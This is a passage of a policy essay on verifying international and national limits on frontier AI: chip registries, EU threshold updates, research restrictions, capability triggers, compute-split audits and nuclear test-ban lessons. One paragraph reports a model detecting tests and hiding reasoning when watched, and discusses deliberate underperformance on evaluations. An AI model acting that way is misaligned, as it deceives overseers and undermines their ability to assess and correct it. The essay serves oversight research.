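Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is "unlikely to disperse in the coming years". They argue that a factory for frontier chips is still too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to last for some years unless violations come to need much less compute. They assess only technical feasibility, not commercial or legal obstacles, and they don't explain how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

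The two positions are easier to reconcile because they concern different periods. A registry could start with the factories that exist now, and the evidence for the years up to 2030 supports Koopmanschap and Barten. Ansari's warning seems right for meters and other new chip features, which would arrive after 2030, when China may have its own EUV machines. Epoch AI's forecasts don't extend past 2030.

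Even if production never spreads, starting a registry early would leave fewer older chips to find. There were about 20 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, and there will be more than twice as many a year later.

Several measurements could show which view is holding up:

| Measurement | Latest figure or forecast | Result that would favour Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM | About 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 | Several million by 2028 |
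| CXMT's capacity for HBM | 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and a forecast of 100,000 in 2028 | 100,000 well before 2028, with good yields |
| Chinese lithography | No EUV machines in production, probably until after 2030 | Working EUV production before 2030 |
| Accelerators made without HBM | Half of Huawei's units in 2026 | Large training runs on such chips |

Measured yields from SMIC and CXMT would be especially useful, because Epoch AI had to assume them. But none of these measurements would show whether a registry could keep track of chips after the sale. Inspectors could test that directly by picking serial numbers at random from a manufacturer's records and asking to see the chips. As with rerunning declared work, 300 checks would probably reveal a 1% shortfall. But 1% of today's stock could be more than 400,000 H100-equivalents, so a treaty with a low limit would need a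 much larger sample.

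## Can the rules be built to adapt?

Algorithms, chips and training methods will keep changing after a law or treaty takes effect. Its drafters can give someone the power to update the rules, or write rules that depend less on how developers train their models.

### Changing the threshold

The EU AI Act already has a procedure for updating its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Article 51* tells the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can do this without a new law. Under *Article 97*, it consults experts from the member states, adopts a "delegated act" and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period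 by three more. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a threshold meant to track that capability would be 1.6 to 2.4 times too high after a wait of three to six months.

Deciding to use the procedure has taken much longer. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. But in April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were about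 to cross the threshold, which is still 10^25.

Adapting the threshold is difficult partly because its two possible purposes call for opposite changes. A threshold meant to pick out the few leading models has to rise as developers use more compute, while one meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability has to fall as algorithms improve. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have reduced companies' paperwork, but also excluded most of this year's Claude models.

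MIRI's draft treaty would allow changes to its thresholds after it took effect. The treaty includes a technical body, but an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as the Council's first members. Scher and colleagues keep the Council small so that fewer parties would have to agree to each change. But while it had only two members, either country could probably block a change that hurt its own companies.

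The limits also cannot be lowered indefinitely in practice. Scher and colleagues use the older estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and reason that the minimum size of the clusters that inspectors must monitor would fall just as fast. The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would then have to drop below one H100 after three years, and inspectors would soon have to monitor the personal computers that the draft exempts.

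### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict the research that makes the limits go out of date. They worry about sudden advances as well as steady progress, because states would have little warning of a sudden one. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given capability 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of normal progress.

The restrictions would cover machine-learning research that contributes to frontier AI and any research that could undermine verification. The coalition could extend them to other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Specialised applications such as self-driving cars would stay legal.

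Research that undermines verification is hard to define. Low-communication training seems to qualify, but companies also have an ordinary reason to adopt it, since it is less disrupted when chips fail. A regulator would have to either ban useful engineering or accept that some of it will help violators.

States would check compliance through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The treaty permits medium-sized training runs, and inspectors would also check that these use only approved methods, such as those on a list. A new method in one of these runs would be evidence of forbidden research.

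A list of approved methods would also help with the technical checks. Proof of learning works only if training proceeds by gradient steps, which the list could require. A developer that wanted to use evolution strategies would have to wait until inspectors had a way to check them. The list could not constrain hidden runs or runs too small to need approval, and Barnett's study suggests that much useful research would fit within runs that small.

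Inspectors will also learn less from interviews as AI systems do more of the research. One person could ask an approved model to design and test new algorithms. Inspectors would then have to read what people ask their models to do, which is far more intrusive than interviewing a known group of specialists.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they point to existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research, including US restrictions on publishing nuclear work. However, nuclear weapons also need materials that governments control, while a new training algorithm may need only a few chips and fits in a short file. Tracking researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they think a company that controlled a superintelligence would hold far more power, and they suggest narrow legal authority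 and multilateral oversight as safeguards. People who doubt that superintelligence is near have much less reason to accept the risk.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, instead recommends that an international agreement make all AI research public. Companies would then have less reason to do research, because their rivals would share the benefits. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* is more cautious about the United States publishing everything on its own, because owners of hidden chips could use the published methods too. Publication makes more sense if inspectors have found nearly all the chips, and secrecy makes more sense if they haven't.

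### Triggers based on capability

A rule can also take effect when a model reaches a certain level of ability, no matter how its developer trained it. The EU AI Act already allows this alongside its compute threshold.

In the United States, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) proposes thresholds for when AI systems that automate AI research would pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. Because they are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, they recommend preparations that would be cheap or useful anyway.

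The AI Futures Project suggests using a single score that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Some of the tests would be private, so that companies could not train for them, and auditors would test models that companies use only internally. The project also proposes a rule that requires no testing, under which companies could use a model to help with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. An auditor can check a training date more easily than a model's abilities, but would still have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

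Its most ambitious option is a limit on risk itself. Several independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require it to stay below 1% a month. The AI Futures Project's example has three companies and a dangerous period of 18 months, which makes 54 company-months. If each carried an independent 1% risk, the total would be

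1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

The example assumes that full speed would bring a 75% chance of an AI takeover and that careful regulation could reduce it to around 40% without the United States falling behind China. The assessors would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, under pressure from companies that want a low number. The AI Futures Project admits that a hostile government could also misuse such judgements more easily than a fixed compute rule, for example to punish a company it disliked.

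Tests of ability have become less reliable as models have improved. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell around half the time that researchers were testing it. Astra also wrote much less reasoning when they told it that someone was reading. A company could also train a model to perform badly on the tests that would trigger a rule. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the relevant tasks and having AI systems search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

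Scher and colleagues want to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it, because afterwards governments would have to control its use as well. Testing a finished model would also be too late for that. Capability triggers could replace a compute threshold more easily for a national regulator than for a treaty, which would still need some way to find the models and get access to them.

### Dividing a company's compute

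In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. One way to pace the research is to limit how much of a company's compute goes to it and leave the rest for customers. This limit doesn't depend on gradient training or on the size of any one run.

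Dean and Larsen describe how a company could show that it was complying. It would log each job's chip type, chip-hours and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and datasets. For inference, it would also include the model and whether the output feeds into training. The company would convert all chip-hours into one unit, such as H100-hours, and AI systems and people would sort the jobs into categories.

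| Category | What it covers | Share in an example without pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | Experiments, data generation, training better models, and internal inference that supports them | 64% |
| Serving customers | Ordinary use of the company's models | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds back into capabilities | Customer inference later used for training | 2% |
| Safeguards | Monitors that look for misuse | 4% |
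| Other research | Work with little effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | Spare chips, downtime and racks not yet running | 7% |

The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of about 30 projects it had classed as having little effect on capabilities. It would pick these projects at random, with probability proportional to their compute. A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen would have the company first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and then move them to a channel with heavier liability, such as financial reports.

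In their example, pacing cuts the share of capabilities work from 66% to 20%. By the formula Tadepalli used, this would slow software progress to about 58% of its former pace if the amount of labour stayed the same. The fixed limits would therefore last longer, but they would still go out of date.

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to get around it. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, a company that reported using 20% on capabilities could actually be using 26%, which is still a large cut from 66%. The AI Futures Project suggests a much tighter split, with at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research. Only 5% would remain for capabilities, so the same error could more than double that share.

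Companies could break some rules without lying. Dean and Larsen are especially worried about companies using outside compute, or classing research that improves capabilities as something else. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, since the compute reserved for customers could otherwise produce training material. It would also make companies publish most of the code and results from their safety research. A company that secretly used its safety research compute to improve its models would then have to share the improvement with its competitors. Some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, would still need to stay secret, and auditors would rule on these exceptions.

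A percentage limit on research compute also needs updating as companies buy more chips. If a company doubles its compute in a year, 20% of the new total equals 40% of the old one. A treaty could set an absolute limit instead, but its parties would then have to agree on how to compare different chips.

The financial cost is lower than a shutdown's because companies could keep selling access to their models. They might be reluctant to act alone, though, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pact among competitors to slow down could break US antitrust law. A government rule would avoid much of that problem but could narrow the US lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't build on American work. It concludes that with limits on compute,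 the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it.

Auditors with an employee's access to company systems would be much harder to arrange between rival states. The AI Futures Project expects an international version to need hardware checks such as taps on network cables. Without them, each country might have to shut down most of its chips for a while.

### Agreeing only to give warning

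States that won't accept a cap might still agree to tell each other about large training runs. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, imagines the United States and China promising to declare in advance any run above a set amount of compute, and to let the other side monitor it. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run secretariat would compare them with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, the secretariat could ask for access to a site.

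If states only had to warn each other about training runs above a compute threshold, no state would have to stop developing AI, so a company would gain less by hiding a run. An outdated threshold would also do less damage than under a ban, because other states would miss a warning they wanted, but no one would have relied on the threshold to prevent a dangerous model from being built.

A deal to warn each other of progress is attractive to both countries only if each fears being surprised more than it values surprising the other. Daley thinks this is plausible when neither expects a small lead to last. A country that expected its lead to bring a permanent advantage would have little reason to reveal its progress, though the country behind would welcome the deal.

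The warning must also arrive in time. If inspectors discover a run after the developer has finished it and copied the model, the system provides "information, not a warning", in Daley's words. He therefore wants checks during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and agreed penalties that begin with tougher inspections. Longer inference could still give a model new abilities without a new training run to declare.

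### The nuclear test ban

Nuclear negotiators also had to decide what to do about activity they could not reliably check. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley says both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept rather than technical calculations. Inspections could also be used for spying.

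The two sides never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where both countries went on testing. A compute treaty that covered only large declared data centres might similarly push developers towards smaller or hidden ones.

By 1974 seismologists could measure large underground explosions well enough for a partial limit. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty prohibited underground tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The verifier now had to estimate how big each explosion was, using a relation of this form:

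m = a + b · log Y

Here m is the strength of the seismic signal, Y is the explosive yield, and a and b are constants that depend on the ground. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan weakened signals less than the rock under Nevada did, so the same explosion looked bigger. Analysts who applied the Nevada constants overestimated the yields of Soviet tests, and in the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of probable violations.

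The treaty didn't enter into force until December 1990. Two years earlier, each country had measured an explosion at the other's test site, and a new protocol then allowed them to measure large tests on site. Better instruments had made a threshold possible, but the two governments needed shared measurements before they would trust it. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but has still not entered into force. Daley notes that an international group of scientists had spent two decades before 1996 developing and testing ideas for its monitoring system.

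A compute limit also uses compute to judge a model's capability. Ho and colleagues' equation for capability has the same form as the seismic one, with the quality of the algorithms and data in place of the effect of the rock. A careful seismic calibration stays useful for decades because the rock under a test site doesn't change, but algorithms and data improve every year, and companies keep much of that work secret.

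As seismologists improved their instruments, they could detect smaller explosions, and the agreements could become stricter. But verifiers of AI training have to find smaller runs each year just to control the same capability. They also can't spend two decades preparing, so Daley recommends short rounds of joint testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.

He adds that some nuclear agreements depended on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. An AI race that might give one country a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. A report from the National Institute for Public Policy goes further and calls treating AI as a weapon that states can count and cap a category error, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over chips, factories, talent and energy. That objection applies more strongly to a cap on development than to an agreement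 to give warning.

### Assurance and secrets

Every way of updating the rules requires the verifier to learn something new about the other side. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance also reveals weaknesses. Missile silos are fairly easy to count from outside, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to look closely at legitimate work. Daley places AI data centres between the two, since they are large and visible but may serve customers, researchers and the military at once.

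Even reports that contain only totals can reveal a lot over time. Records of chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. The other side could store the data and analyse them later with better AI. Daley argues that this creates a cycle in which fear of spying makes a state share less, sharing less leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

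The checks that return only a verdict or a hash are a partial answer, because they show the verifier little beyond what it needs. Daley calls this property "filterability" and says nobody has shown that monitoring of frontier AI can achieve it against a hostile state. He also wants states to test ways of cheating in advance, with agreed assumptions and published ranges of uncertainty, so that opponents of a deal would find it harder to invent a new technical objection each time one came close.

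Some of this work has begun. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues examine how the two countries could turn broad AI safety goals into specific, checkable claims. They group the possible checks into oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. They also discuss how the countries could develop verification tools that both would trust.

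The Institute for Progress wants the US government to use its official talks with China to prepare verification measures too. Beijing announced those talks as a formal result of the May 2026 summit, but Washington had not issued a matching statement when the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared.
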